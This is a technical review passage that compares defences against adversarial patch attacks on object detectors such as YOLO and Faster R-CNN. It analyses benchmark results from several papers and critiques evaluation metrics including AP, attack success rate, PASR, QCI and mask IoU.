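Zheng and colleagues tested nine defences against an appearing attack. They used the AA method to make a patch that YOLOv2 would report as a person, pasted it into INRIA-Person test images that contain no people, and ran six detectors on the patched images. The score is again the AP for people, but here a lower number is better. Calculating AP requires ground-truth boxes, and these images have no people to supply them, so the patch's own box presumably serves as the ground truth, as in the tests by Ma and colleagues.

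The last column of the table gives each defence's average AP against hiding attacks on the same six detectors, calculated from the benchmark's main results. Higher is better in that column.

| Defence | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | SSD | Mask R-CNN | Faster R-CNN | Hiding attacks, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.43 | 23.36 | 12.93 | 2.99 | 1.78 | 10.59 | 30.3 |
| NutNet | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 79.5 |
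| NAPGuard | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 79.3 |
| PAD | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 77.0 |
| LGS | 3.13 | 2.61 | 0.09 | 1.48 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 74.3 |
| Ad-YOLO | 35.13 | 25.84 | 14.48 | 4.65 | 2.76 | 13.25 | 65.8 |
| SAC | 18.23 | 24.07 | 10.96 | 7.01 | 1.79 | 6.20 | 62.4 |
| DIFFender | 6.72 | 11.29 | 0.81 | 12.58 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 62.0 |
| Jedi | 19.26 | 11.31 | 2.93 | 3.23 | 1.41 | 6.03 | 61.1 |
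| Zmask | 6.50 | 9.66 | 5.23 | 12.01 | 2.16 | 2.42 | 60.8 |

PAD and NutNet stopped the attack completely, and NAPGuard almost did. Ad-YOLO gave no protection. Zheng and colleagues explain that Ad-YOLO, which is built on YOLOv2, can still recognise pedestrians. The attacker optimised this patch to look like a person to YOLOv2, so Ad-YOLO also labels it "person". The benchmark masks only what Ad-YOLO labels "patch", so the patch stays in the image. NAPGuard's results fit this explanation, because "patch" is its only class and it cannot label the patch "person".

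The explanation accounts for Ad-YOLO's score on YOLOv2, which is nearly the same as with no defence, but not for the increases on the other five detectors, such as from 10.59 to 13.25 on Faster R-CNN. If Ad-YOLO had missed the patch and masked nothing, those scores would not have changed.

Zheng and colleagues' own figures contradict their claim that only Ad-YOLO made matters worse. On SSD, the AP rose from 2.99 with no defence to 7.01 with SAC, 12.58 with DIFFender, 12.01 with Zmask and 3.23 with Jedi. SAC also did slightly worse than no defence on YOLOv3, as did Zmask on Mask R-CNN.

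The result for SAC on SSD is probably not due to chance, because Ma and colleagues found the same effect on APRICOT, where SAC raised the success rate of untargeted attacks on SSD from 31.5% to 43.7%. Black areas that SSD detects as objects could be part of the reason.

### Does the goal change the ranking?

Zheng and colleagues conclude from this test that attack goals "are not the primary factor influencing the defense performance". The top of the table supports this conclusion, since the four best defences against hiding attacks (NutNet, NAPGuard, PAD and LGS) are also the four best against the appearing attack. This makes sense because a defence that reliably finds a patch can remove it whatever its purpose.

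In the lower half of the table, by contrast, Ad-YOLO leads the remaining five defences against hiding attacks but is the worst of all nine against the appearing attack. SAC is next against hiding attacks and second to last against the appearing attack.

The test is also too small to support a general conclusion. It uses a single patch, which was made for YOLOv2 and works well only on that detector and YOLOv3. On the other four detectors, the AP without a defence is between 1.78 and 12.93, which leaves a defence little to remove. The pictures also contain no people, so the test does not penalise a defence for masking too much. The perfect scores of PAD and NutNet show that no false people remained, but not whether real people nearby would still have been detected after the masking.

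Ma and colleagues compared the two goals using more patches and found a different order. For hiding attacks, they pasted patches from three methods onto people in INRIA-Person images and tested YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and DETR. For appearing attacks, they used 873 APRICOT photographs and tested Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet.

| Defence | Hiding: mAP (higher is better) | Appearing, targeted: success rate | Appearing, untargeted: success rate |
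|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 8.2% | 42.4% |
| SAC | 70.1 | 3.0% | 41.1% |
| Jedi | 83.4 | 3.3% | 33.7% |
| NutNet | 81.2 | 3.3% | 25.0% |
| PAD | 87.2 | 1.7% | 33.8% |
| DisPatch | 89.3 | 1.3% | 24.8% |

Apart from DisPatch, PAD was the best defence against hiding attacks and targeted appearing attacks, but NutNet was clearly better against untargeted appearing attacks. The same reversal occurs on Faster R-CNN, the only detector in both tests. Against hiding attacks, PAD averaged an mAP of 90.1 and NutNet 76.3, but untargeted appearing attacks succeeded 39.8% of the time against PAD and 33.8% against NutNet. The two tests differed in more than the attacker's goal, because one used pasted patches and the other used photographs of printed ones.

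PAD's perfect score in one test and its 33.8% failure rate in the other may differ partly because the tests count different errors. Zheng and colleagues counted only false detections of people. The untargeted APRICOT test counts false detections of any class, so the attack succeeds if a detector labels PAD's black rectangle a television.

Zheng and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds only in a weak form. A defence that finds patches well will usually help against both hiding and appearing attacks, but its rank against hiding attacks does not reliably predict its rank against appearing attacks. A stronger test would use an appearing patch made for each detector, in images that also contain real people.

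### Relabelling has had little testing

The APDE benchmark has no separate test for mislabelling attacks. It includes a patch from UPC, an attack that can make a detector report a person as a dog, but Zheng and colleagues used it to study patch shape. They scored it by the AP for people, which falls in the same way whether the detector misses the person or labels them as a dog.

Wang, Ni and colleagues call these attacks altering attacks. They write that the certified defences DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker work only against hiding attacks and fail against altering attacks. The guarantees of both defences do cover only hiding attacks. But Wang, Ni and colleagues did not test whether the defences fail against altering attacks, because all eight attacks in their detector experiments hide people.

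Those experiments do provide new evidence on hiding attacks. The paper's own defence, APEX, had the highest mAP in 37 of 40 combinations of attack and detector, ahead of LGS, SAC, Jedi, ObjectSeeker and PAD. Its lead was often largest on naturalistic patches. Against flower-patterned patches on YOLOv3, its mAP was 76.84, compared with 60.23 for PAD and 15.67 without a defence.

APEX might do less well against relabelling, because it searches for patches only in regions where the detector has a confidence of at least 0.1 in a protected class such as "person". This works for hiding attacks because they usually push the confidence below the reporting threshold without bringing it close to zero. If a relabelling attack makes the detector confidently label a person as a dog, there may be no "person" box at all, and APEX would never examine the region.

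The most direct evidence on relabelling comes from *Fight Fire with Fire*, which includes 1,530 images attacked with UPC. Its tests score how accurately a defence flags attacked images, using F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. They don't measure whether the defence restores the right label. Across five tests on YOLO detectors, ObjectSeeker scored 0.72 to 0.93 against AdvPatch, a hiding attack, and 0.60 to 0.87 against UPC. DetectorGuard did better against UPC (0.59 to 0.75) than against AdvPatch (0.14 to 0.33).

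These figures are unimpressive, though they don't show the complete failure that Wang, Ni and colleagues describe. An alarm that goes off on every image would score 0.67 when half of the images are attacked, and ObjectSeeker flagged 28% of all clean images.

SAC scored between 0 and 0.33 against UPC. The attacker's goal probably didn't cause these low scores, since SAC did equally badly against naturalistic hiding patches. Its training data included neither type of patch.

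### When one success is enough

All of these scores treat each image separately, but the attacker's goals are not equally hard to achieve against a system that stores its detections. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four commercial car models by showing each a road sign for one to three seconds and then covering it. Three of the four still had the sign in memory a minute later and cleared it only after driving past its position.

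An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an attack that invents a sign has to succeed only once. If an attack always fails in the first half of the approach and always succeeds in the second half, its success rate per frame is 50% for either goal. But the hiding attack succeeds 0% of the time, because the car detects the real sign in the first half and remembers it, and the appearing attack succeeds 100% of the time, because the car registers the fake sign in the second half.

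Wang, Xie and colleagues turn this into a formula. They divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign. If the attack succeeds with probability x in each stretch, then:

success of a hiding attack = x^m

success of an appearing attack = 1 − (1 − x)^m

They then applied the hiding measure to three published attacks on stop signs, using printed patches and full access to the detector. One attack's success rate fell from an average of 56.8% per frame to 6.6% for the whole approach. The rates for the other two fell from 47.5% to 5.2% and from 87.1% to 45.1%.

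By the same arithmetic, if a defence cuts both kinds of attack to a 20% success rate in each of five stretches, the hiding attack succeeds on 0.03% of approaches and the appearing attack on 67%. The formula treats the stretches as independent, but a patch that fails in one stretch is probably more likely to fail in the next, which would narrow the gap. Even so, a defence for such a car needs a much lower failure rate per frame against invented signs than against hidden ones.

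## Measuring whether the attacked object is still detected

A failure rate per frame depends on a rule for when the detector has failed. This is hard to decide because the detector often still outputs a box for a patched object, such as a box around only a person's head, or an accurate box whose confidence has dropped to 0.3. Researchers treat these cases differently, so the same image can count as a complete success or a complete failure for the attacker.

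### One scene under five metrics

Suppose a detector finds four people in an image, each with one accurate box, and reports no false alarms. An attacker then puts a patch on all four, and the detector returns the following:

- Person A has no box.
- Person B has two boxes, one around the head and one around the legs, with confidences of 0.7 and 0.6. Neither reaches an IoU of 0.5 with B's true box.
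- Person C has an accurate box with a confidence of 0.3.
- Person D has an accurate box with a confidence of 0.9.

The four stand far enough apart that no box touches anyone else.

For AP@0.5, the boxes on C and D are correct and the two fragments on B are false positives. Recall rises by 0.25 at a precision of 1 (D) and by another 0.25 at a precision of 2/4 (C), so AP is 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375, or 37.5%, down from 100% before the attack.

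The false negative rate (FNR) ignores false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues define it as the share of real objects that the detector misses:

FNR = false negatives / (false negatives + true positives)

A common form of the attack success rate (ASR) is the same quantity written another way. Yuxin Cao and colleagues, in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, give it as:

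ASR = 1 − true positives / real objects

A person counts as detected here only if a box reaches an IoU of 0.5 and passes the confidence threshold. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, only D qualifies, so the ASR is 75%. At 0.25, C qualifies too, and the ASR is 50%.

In their physical tests of adversarial clothes, Zhang and colleagues scored whole images instead. They counted an attack as successful if no "person" box in the image had both an IoU and a confidence above 0.5. D still has such a box, so the attack on this image counts as a failure.

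Cao and colleagues also score whole images, but with nearly the opposite rule. Their Practical Attack Success Rate (PASR) counts an attack on an image as successful if at least one person in the image has no overlapping box at all. Person A meets that condition, so the attack succeeds.

The last metric, mean confidence, is the average confidence that the detector assigns to the real objects. If A and B both count as zero, the mean is (0 + 0 + 0.3 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.30. If B's better fragment counts, the mean is 0.475.

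| Metric | Unit | Score at confidence threshold 0.5 | Score at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP@0.5 | Ranked list of boxes | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| ASR or FNR, per object | Object | 75% | 50% |
| ASR, rule of Zhang and colleagues | Image or video frame | 0% | 0% (with their threshold lowered to 0.25) |
| PASR | Image | 100% | 100% |
| Mean confidence | Object | 0.30 or 0.475 | 0.30 or 0.475 |

AP and mean confidence are the same in both columns because evaluators normally calculate them before applying the threshold of the deployed system.

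The rule suits the data for which Zhang and colleagues chose it, though it gives an absurd-looking 0% for this scene and would be a poor choice for crowded images. They filmed two actors separately, each turning in a circle, took frames at even intervals, and averaged the results over the two. Each frame contains one person, so scoring by image and scoring by object give the same result.

### Thresholds and denominators

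Person C alone changes the ASR from 50% to 75%, so an ASR without a stated confidence threshold is hard to interpret. Chow and colleagues point out that the system's owner chooses this threshold, and that Faster R-CNN uses 0.70 by default. Zhang and colleagues used 0.5, while Ma and colleagues used 0.3 for appearing attacks. One remedy is to report results over a range of thresholds. Chow and colleagues plotted the number of detected objects against the threshold for their hiding attack, and the attack reduced that number at every threshold.

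Papers also disagree about which objects belong in the denominator. Like Chow and colleagues, Cao and colleagues count only objects the detector found before the attack, whereas other evaluators count all objects labelled by humans. If the scene also contained a fifth person whom the detector missed even without a patch, the detector would miss three of the five labelled people at a confidence threshold of 0.25, giving an FNR of 60%. The ASR over people detected before the attack would still be 50%. Only the ASR isolates the damage from the patch, because the FNR also includes the detector's ordinary mistakes.

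Some papers count an attack as successful only when every box in the image disappears. Nguyen and colleagues list this rule as one version of the "fooling ratio". They also list the "image-level blind degree", which is the share of images where the detector still finds at least one object. A higher blind degree means a weaker attack, despite the name. The four-person image scores 0% on this version of the fooling ratio and 100% on the blind degree.

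The IoU threshold also affects AP. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) averages AP over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which penalises loose boxes. If the boxes on C and D both have an IoU of 0.77, they count as correct at six of the ten usual thresholds, and the average AP is 22.5 instead of 37.5. The paper also applies patches to people with a probability of 0.5, so its score mixes people with and without patches.

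The abbreviation mAP adds to the confusion, because Nguyen and colleagues use it for an average over IoU thresholds rather than over classes.

Reporting an object-level miss rate next to AP avoids some of these ambiguities. *REAP* (2022), a benchmark of patches on traffic signs, reports both mean FNR and mAP for six sign detectors. The two kinds of measure can agree. In the benchmark of Zheng and colleagues, NutNet had the lowest ASR and the highest mean AP, although its mean AP was only slightly higher than PAD's (76.53 against 76.12).

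### The case for PASR

Cao and colleagues argue that AP and ASR both exaggerate how dangerous a patch is to pedestrians. With person B, for example, the patch has split one good box into two fragments. Neither reaches an IoU of 0.5, so B counts as missed, and AP falls even further because each fragment also counts as a false alarm. But a self-driving car still has reason to brake if it receives two boxes where B is standing, or a single box around B's upper body. Cao and colleagues expect the car to slow down or stop for this "smaller" pedestrian, so they do not regard the attack as a success.

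They therefore define success in three steps:

1. The attack succeeds on a person if every predicted box has an IoU of exactly 0 with that person's true box.
2. It succeeds on an image if it succeeds on at least one person in the image.
3. PASR is the share of images on which it succeeds, out of all images where the detector found at least one person before the attack.

The second step reflects the view that missing one pedestrian can cause a collision, however many others the detector finds. An average over people could look good even if the detector misses the person directly in front of the car.

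Cao and colleagues also appeal to regulation. They say the US standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS No. 127, requires a 100% pass rate in its mandated tests. This supports a strict standard for the whole vehicle, but it doesn't settle how to score a single image, because a car could fail to detect a pedestrian in several frames and still stop in time.

*Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) suggests a different reason to discount fragments. It scores whether the boxes that an attack produces look natural, on the grounds that an anomaly detector would probably notice an absurdly small one. A shop's system might therefore respond to a fragment even if it could not identify the product. The paper also adds a disappearance rate for objects, because mAP and average recall alone describe hiding, appearing and mislabelling attacks poorly.

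### How much PASR changes the results

Cao and colleagues compared 14 attacks, including their own, P3A. The table shows some of their results on Faster R-CNN, averaged over eight datasets. The attackers had optimised these patches against YOLOv2, so the test measures how well the patches transfer to another detector.

| Patch | mAP (lower means a stronger attack) | ASR | PASR |
|---|---|---|---|
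| Random noise | 82.50 | 17.04 | 23.07 |
| AdvPatch | 74.70 | 24.37 | 31.56 |
| NAP (naturalistic) | 65.01 | 34.42 | 43.06 |
| AdvTshirt | 62.86 | 36.50 | 44.91 |
| T-SEA | 53.39 | 32.41 | 26.03 |
| P3A | 27.00 | 52.55 | 47.46 |

T-SEA is the second-strongest of the 14 attacks by mAP, the fifth by ASR and the weakest by PASR, about three points above random noise. T-SEA would produce this pattern if it often left fragments. The extra boxes lower mAP the most, ASR counts the person as missed but excludes the false alarms, and PASR counts the person as detected.

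P3A comes first on all three metrics, but its lead varies greatly. It beats AdvTshirt by almost 36 points of mAP, 16 points of ASR and less than 3 points of PASR. On YOLOv2, the detector the patches were made for, the metrics agree much better, with P3A first and T-SEA second on all three.

Switching to PASR can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. With patches optimised against YOLOv5 and tested on INRIA-Person with seven other detectors, P3A looked stronger than T-SEA by mAP (34.16 against 55.73) and ASR (48.61 against 40.60), but weaker by PASR (21.65 against 28.41), even though Cao and colleagues designed P3A with PASR in mind. P3A's optimiser lowers the product of a box's confidence and its IoU with the largest person in the image, and an attack can reduce that product by shrinking or shifting the box without removing it. They describe such failures, in which one box remained on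 the head and another covered the patch and lower body.

Cao and colleagues take such disagreements as evidence that mAP does not reflect the true effect of an attack. The disagreements show that the choice of metric matters, but they cannot establish which metric is right, because that depends on whether a car would brake for the fragments.

PAD's results on driving images, where the defence sometimes made attacks more successful, are also PASR values. The metric may have contributed to those increases. If PAD's mask removes the last fragment on a person, that person changes from detected to missed under PASR but was already missed under ASR. Cao and colleagues report only PASR for PAD, so their results don't show how often this happened.

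### Stray boxes and crowded images

PASR's detection criterion is very lenient because any IoU above zero is enough. Suppose the detector misses a person whose box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, but finds someone of the same size standing next to them. If the two people's boxes overlap by a strip five pixels wide, the IoU is 1,000 / 39,000, or about 0.03, and PASR counts the missed person as detected. This can happen often in a crowd.

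The published formula also compares only the positions of boxes, not their labels. Read literally, it would count a person as detected even if the detector labelled them a dog. That may be acceptable for a car that would brake for either, but it makes PASR unsuitable for mislabelling attacks.

PASR, by contrast, is very strict at the image level. If each person independently has a 10% chance of having no overlapping box, PASR is 10% with one person per image, 41% (1 − 0.9⁵) with five, and 65% with ten. The patch is equally effective on each person in all three cases, so a higher PASR on a different dataset may mean only that its images contain more people.

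This probably helps explain why even random noise reached a PASR of 23.07 on Faster R-CNN. It also complicates the claim that ASR exaggerates attacks. A person with no overlapping box also counts as missed under ASR, so PASR could never be higher than ASR if both metrics scored individual people. Yet on Faster R-CNN, PASR was higher for 12 of the 14 attacks, because scoring whole images raised it by more than the lenient overlap rule lowered it.

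Keeping the overlap rule but scoring each person individually would separate the two effects. In the four-person scene, this version gives 25% at a confidence threshold of 0.25, because only A is completely missed. At a threshold of 0.5 it gives 50%, because C's low-confidence box is also discarded. Cao and colleagues report PASR, mAP and ASR, but not this intermediate figure.

PASR also treats every pedestrian as equally important. The argument for PASR is about people in or near the car's path, but an image counts as a successful attack even if the only undetected person is far away on the pavement.

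The assumption about braking remains untested. In their physical test, Cao and colleagues filmed with a phone from a car approaching a person at about 7 km/h and ran detectors on the video, without connecting them to a braking system. A car that estimates distance from the height or lower edge of a box could misjudge how far away a person is if the box covers only the head.

For that test, Cao and colleagues used another measure, the longest unbroken period in which the person was not detected. With P3A it lasted 69 frames, or 2.30 seconds, compared with 12 frames for AdvPatch, 9 for T-SEA and 5 for NAP. This measure is more informative about a collision than the share of frames missed, because 69 missed frames scattered through a video would leave many chances to detect the person. But the result comes from one slow approach in one place, and they acknowledge that they could not fully control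 the conditions.

### Boxes that remain but are wrong

A system without human labels can't calculate AP while it is running. It can count its detections, and a sudden drop might reveal an attack. This only works if accuracy and the number of detections fall together. Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, introduced the Quality Corruption Index (QCI) to check whether they do:

QCI = (1 − mAP under attack / mAP on clean images) × 100 − DRR

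The detection rate reduction (DRR) is the percentage of detections that disappear. In the four-person scene, AP falls from 100 to 37.5, a drop of 62.5%. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detector returns four boxes both before and after the attack, so DRR is 0, QCI is +62.5, and an alarm based on the number of boxes would not go off.

Kang and Baek used faint noise over the whole image rather than patches. They attacked four detectors built from spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses, as well as the conventional detectors from which these derive. The noise was meant to lower the confidence of all detections, and it was tested on 1,000 COCO images. One spiking detector, EMS-YOLO, behaved unusually:

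| Detector | Largest change per pixel | Drop in mAP | Drop in detections (DRR) | QCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMS-YOLO | 2/255 | 59.1% | 75.4% | −16.3 |
| EMS-YOLO | 4/255 | 81.0% | 72.2% | +8.8 |
| EMS-YOLO | 8/255 | 92.0% | 29.0% | +63.0 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 8/255 | 95.9% | 99.6% | −3.7 |

With the strongest noise, EMS-YOLO kept 71% of its detections while its mAP fell from 0.528 to 0.042. In one example, it returned five boxes before the attack and five after, but the second five were all in places with no object. YOLOv3-tiny lost almost all of its boxes, which is the usual goal of a hiding attack.

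The other three spiking detectors mainly lost their boxes too, so the failure may be specific to EMS-YOLO. The failure also depended on the attack. Kang and Baek had optimised the noise in 10 steps, but QCI fell to +5.6 with 100 steps and to +0.4 with a stronger optimiser. These experiments therefore provide no evidence that patches commonly cause this failure in ordinary detectors.

Kang and Baek show why counting boxes is a poor way to evaluate a defence. They tried ten methods of cleaning the image before EMS-YOLO processed it. By box count, cleaning appeared to do harm, because the loss of detections rose from 31.5% to between 58% and 75%. But the best method achieved an mAP of 0.249, which is less than half of the clean score but well above the 0.042 in the main experiment. Cleaning had removed many of the wrong boxes without restoring most of the correct ones.

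QCI is a difference between two percentages, so a value near zero can mean either that the attack did nothing or that it removed everything, as with YOLOv3-tiny. A high value doesn't show where the wrong boxes are. Half of the boxes in the four-person scene are fragments on B, which Cao and colleagues would accept as detections, whereas the five boxes in the EMS-YOLO example are nowhere near an object. Readers therefore need both percentages and some information about where the boxes are.

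### Boxes that are right but too faint

AP can also miss a failure, because it depends on the order of the boxes, not on the confidence scores themselves. If every confidence in the four-person scene is multiplied by 0.3, the order stays the same and AP is still 37.5. But D's box drops from 0.9 to 0.27, and a system with a threshold of 0.5 now reports nobody.

This can happen because the mAP calculation usually includes boxes that a deployed system would discard. Kang and Baek followed the standard COCO procedure and calculated mAP from all boxes with a confidence of at least 0.001, but they counted a box as a detection only if its confidence was at least 0.25.

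*ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) uses mean confidence as its main metric for attacks that put a patch on a car's roof to hide the car from an aerial camera. Mean confidence directly measures how close the patch comes to hiding the car. The paper also reports AP because mean confidence is measured only on real objects and so misses false alarms.

ARMOR is a way of training a detector with few labelled images. It blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes and puts patches of random pixels on the cars, so that the detector learns to rely on the visible parts of a car. A final stage adds ordinary backgrounds again. Wang, Lau and colleagues trained several versions of YOLOv3 and tested each on 63 images of a side street, with a patch optimised against that version:

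| Training | Mean confidence under attack | AP under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning with simulated weather | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| Random patches and blacked-out backgrounds added | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Full ARMOR, with the final stage | 0.62 | 0.97 |

Under attack, the first model's average confidence in the cars is 0.14, far below the usual threshold of 0.5, so a deployed system would fail to report most of them. Its AP remains high, almost unaffected by the attack, because the model gives nearly everything else an even lower score.

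The second model, by contrast, is fairly confident about the cars, but it has learned to treat anything that isn't black as a possible object, and it produces many false alarms on ordinary images. Mean confidence alone would make it look almost as good as full ARMOR. Only the third model does well on both measures.

Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would let the first model report many of the cars again, perhaps with few false alarms. AP correctly indicates that some threshold might separate cars from everything else, but that is of little use unless the owner can adjust the threshold under attack rather than keeping it fixed at 0.5.

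Mean confidence hides how scores vary from object to object. The mean is 0.5 whether every car scores 0.5 or half score 1 and half score 0. For full ARMOR, the mean is 0.62 and the standard deviation is 0.20. A car one standard deviation below the mean would score 0.42, so the system probably still misses some cars. Detectors also scale their confidence scores differently, so the metric is more reliable for comparing defences on one detector than for comparing detectors.

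### Choosing a metric for the question

AP and an object-level ASR at a stated confidence threshold are the most useful pair of metrics for comparing defences against hiding attacks, since the others measure something narrower. AP counts the false alarms that ASR ignores, and ASR shows what the system would miss at the threshold it actually uses.

| Question | Metric | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
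| Do real objects score higher than false alarms? | AP | The IoU threshold, and the lowest confidence included |
| How many attacked objects does the system miss? | ASR or FNR per object | The confidence threshold, and whether objects missed before the attack count |
| In how many images does someone have no box at all? | PASR | The number of people per image, and the score for random noise |
| How close does the patch come to hiding an object? | Mean confidence | The spread of the scores, and AP |
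| Would the number of detections reveal the attack? | QCI | The drop in mAP and the drop in detections separately |
| For how long does an approaching camera miss someone? | Longest run of missed frames | Speed, distance and frame rate |

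## Patch detection accuracy and protection of the object

All of these metrics require running an object detector on the defended images. Some papers skip that step and score only how well a defence finds the patch. NAPGuard's headline result of 92.24 is one such score.

Patch detection accuracy is useful to measure separately, partly because the test takes little compute. The evaluator runs the defence once per image and compares its output with the known position of the patch. For a defence that works on the image alone, such as NAPGuard or PAD, the result holds whichever detector comes afterwards. Zmask and APEX use the detector's own features or boxes to find patches, so their results can change with the detector. A separate score also helps to explain failures. If the detector still misses a person after masking, the evaluator can't tell from the AP for people whether the mask missed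 the patch or covered the person.

Wu and colleagues add that locating a patch identifies the source of the malicious content and prepares the image for other defences. They left it to future work to use NAPGuard as the first step of a complete defence.

### Patch AP and mask overlap

Patch AP is AP@0.5 with "patch" as the only class. This suits NAPGuard, which outputs boxes, but many defences output irregular masks. Wu and colleagues converted those masks into boxes before scoring them, and some defences scored very low. LGS, which marks many areas outside the patch, got a patch AP of 5.71, compared with 54.88 for Ad-YOLO.

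In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, however, LGS protected people better than Ad-YOLO, with a mean AP for people of 71.58 against 63.12. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different images and different versions of both defences. Still, it shows that a defence with a patch AP near zero can be useful.

Zheng and colleagues replaced patch AP with mean intersection over union (mIoU), which compares the masks pixel by pixel. In image n, TP_n is the number of patch pixels that the defence masks, FP_n is the number of background pixels that it masks by mistake, and FN_n is the number of patch pixels that it misses. The benchmark reports two versions of the score for N images:

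SmIoU = Σ TP_n / Σ (TP_n + FP_n + FN_n)

NmIoU = (1/N) × Σ [ TP_n / (TP_n + FP_n + FN_n) ]

SmIoU pools the pixels of all images before dividing, so large patches and large errors dominate it. NmIoU calculates a score for each image and then averages, so every image has equal weight. Here are two images, one with a large patch and one with a small patch:

| | Correct pixels | False pixels | Missed pixels | IoU |
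|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large patch | 900 | 100 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Small patch | 10 | 10 | 80 | 0.10 |
| Both, pooled | 910 | 110 | 80 | 0.83 |

SmIoU is 0.83 and NmIoU is 0.50. The defence has almost entirely missed the small patch, and only NmIoU makes this obvious.

### What the gap between the scores reveals

In the benchmark, SAC, Ad-YOLO, NAPGuard and NutNet had a higher SmIoU than NmIoU, while the other defences had a lower SmIoU than NmIoU. Zheng and colleagues interpret a lower SmIoU as a sign of over-masking. PAD, for instance, sometimes masks large areas of background, and pooling gives those areas a lot of weight.

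Comparing NmIoU with SmIoU detects occasional heavy over-masking but can miss a defence that over-masks in every image. Suppose a defence fully masks a 100-pixel patch in each of two images, but also masks 1,900 background pixels in the second. The two IoUs are 1 and 0.05, so NmIoU is 0.53, while SmIoU is 200/2,100, or 0.10, and the gap between the scores reveals the over-masking. If the defence instead masks 400 background pixels along with the patch in every image, both scores are 0.20 and there is no gap.

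NutNet may be such a case. Its SmIoU is higher than its NmIoU, which should indicate little over-masking, yet according to the benchmark's supplementary material, NutNet and LGS tend to mistake background for a patch. Pixel precision, the share of masked pixels that belong to a patch, would measure over-masking more directly.

### NAPGuard finds patches better, but NutNet protects at least as well

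In the benchmark, NAPGuard located patches far better than any other defence. NutNet's masks were only average, but attacks had the lowest success rate against it. The table gives SmIoU and the AP for people for these two defences and PAD under five of the attacks.

| Attack | No defence: AP | NAPGuard: SmIoU | NAPGuard: AP | NutNet: SmIoU | NutNet: AP | PAD: SmIoU | PAD: AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
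| T-SEA | 36.57 | 77.18 | 79.21 | 18.05 | 68.03 | 23.88 | 73.55 |
| AdvPatch | 33.89 | 65.18 | 74.36 | 20.80 | 72.32 | 21.35 | 68.36 |
| TC-EGA (texture) | 44.41 | 49.23 | 68.20 | 43.79 | 80.16 | 21.38 | 72.78 |
| GNAP (naturalistic) | 73.48 | 10.59 | 81.26 | 38.86 | 80.50 | 25.45 | 83.15 |
| DM-NAP (naturalistic) | 71.23 | 35.01 | 74.01 | 13.04 | 81.32 | 18.60 | 84.59 |

SmIoU and AP diverge most clearly on DM-NAP, where NAPGuard's SmIoU is nearly three times NutNet's but its AP is more than seven points lower. PAD has the best AP against both naturalistic attacks, though its SmIoU is about 25 or less.

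The GNAP row shows why the location score is still worth having. GNAP patches barely work even without a defence, so NAPGuard's AP of 81.26 looks like its best result even though it mostly fails to find them (its SmIoU is 10.59). NAPGuard would probably do badly against a more powerful patch that looked similar, and readers could not tell this from the AP alone.

### How a poor mask can protect well

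IoU treats all wrong pixels alike, but the detector doesn't. Take the person from the first section, who fills a box of 100 × 200 pixels and has a 50 × 50 patch on the chest. These three masks all have an IoU of 0.5 with the patch:

- a mask over half of the patch and nothing else;
- a mask over the whole patch and another 2,500 pixels of the person;
- a mask over the whole patch and 2,500 pixels of the wall behind the person.

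The mask that spills onto the wall removes the patch and does almost no harm. The mask that spills onto the person also removes the patch, but it blacks out a quarter of the person's bounding box, so the detector may no longer find the person. The half mask leaves the whole person intact, but it works only if the remaining half of the patch is too weak to fool the detector.

Masking part of a patch often seems to be enough to stop the attack. *Jujutsu* (2021), which presents a defence for image classifiers, reports that once 75% of a patch is masked, attackers can hardly produce one that works. For object detectors, the best evidence comes from Jing and colleagues, who measured "patch localization recall", the share of patches of which the defence masks at least half. The defence Jedi reached a recall of only 9.38% on 75 × 75 DPatch patches, but it raised the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 52.52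 to 94.15. This could be because Jedi masked small parts of the patches, or because it resizes the image, which is how Jing and colleagues explain its effect on the APRICOT photographs.

Mean IoU also doesn't show how the errors are spread over the patches. Suppose one defence masks seven patches out of ten perfectly and misses the other three, while another masks 60% of every patch. The first has the higher mean IoU, 0.7 against 0.6, but it leaves three people hidden, while the second leaves nobody hidden if masking 60% is enough to disable a patch. NAPGuard either draws a box around a patch or leaves it intact, whereas NutNet checks small blocks separately and can damage part of a patch without detecting all of it. This difference would produce the DM-NAP results, but Zheng and colleagues don't report the coverage of individual patches, which could confirm the explanation.

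The same uncertainty affects NAPGuard's results in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*. Its patch AP halved on high-resolution driving images and fell by 80% when averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which indicates that many of the boxes it drew fitted the patches badly. Some of those undersized boxes might still have disabled the patch, but the paper scored NAPGuard only on how accurately it located patches.

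### How far apart are the two measures?

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the AP of the attacked object, unlike patch detection accuracy, "shows high consistency with defense performance". This is partly true by definition, because they measure defence performance by the AP for people and the attack success rate, which both depend on whether the detector still finds the person. An independent check would need to measure something other than the detector's boxes, such as whether a car brakes in time.

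NutNet also leads NAPGuard by only 0.59 points on one of these measures, mean AP across the benchmark. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that NAPGuard's much better masks did not protect people better overall, but weaker evidence that NutNet protects them better.

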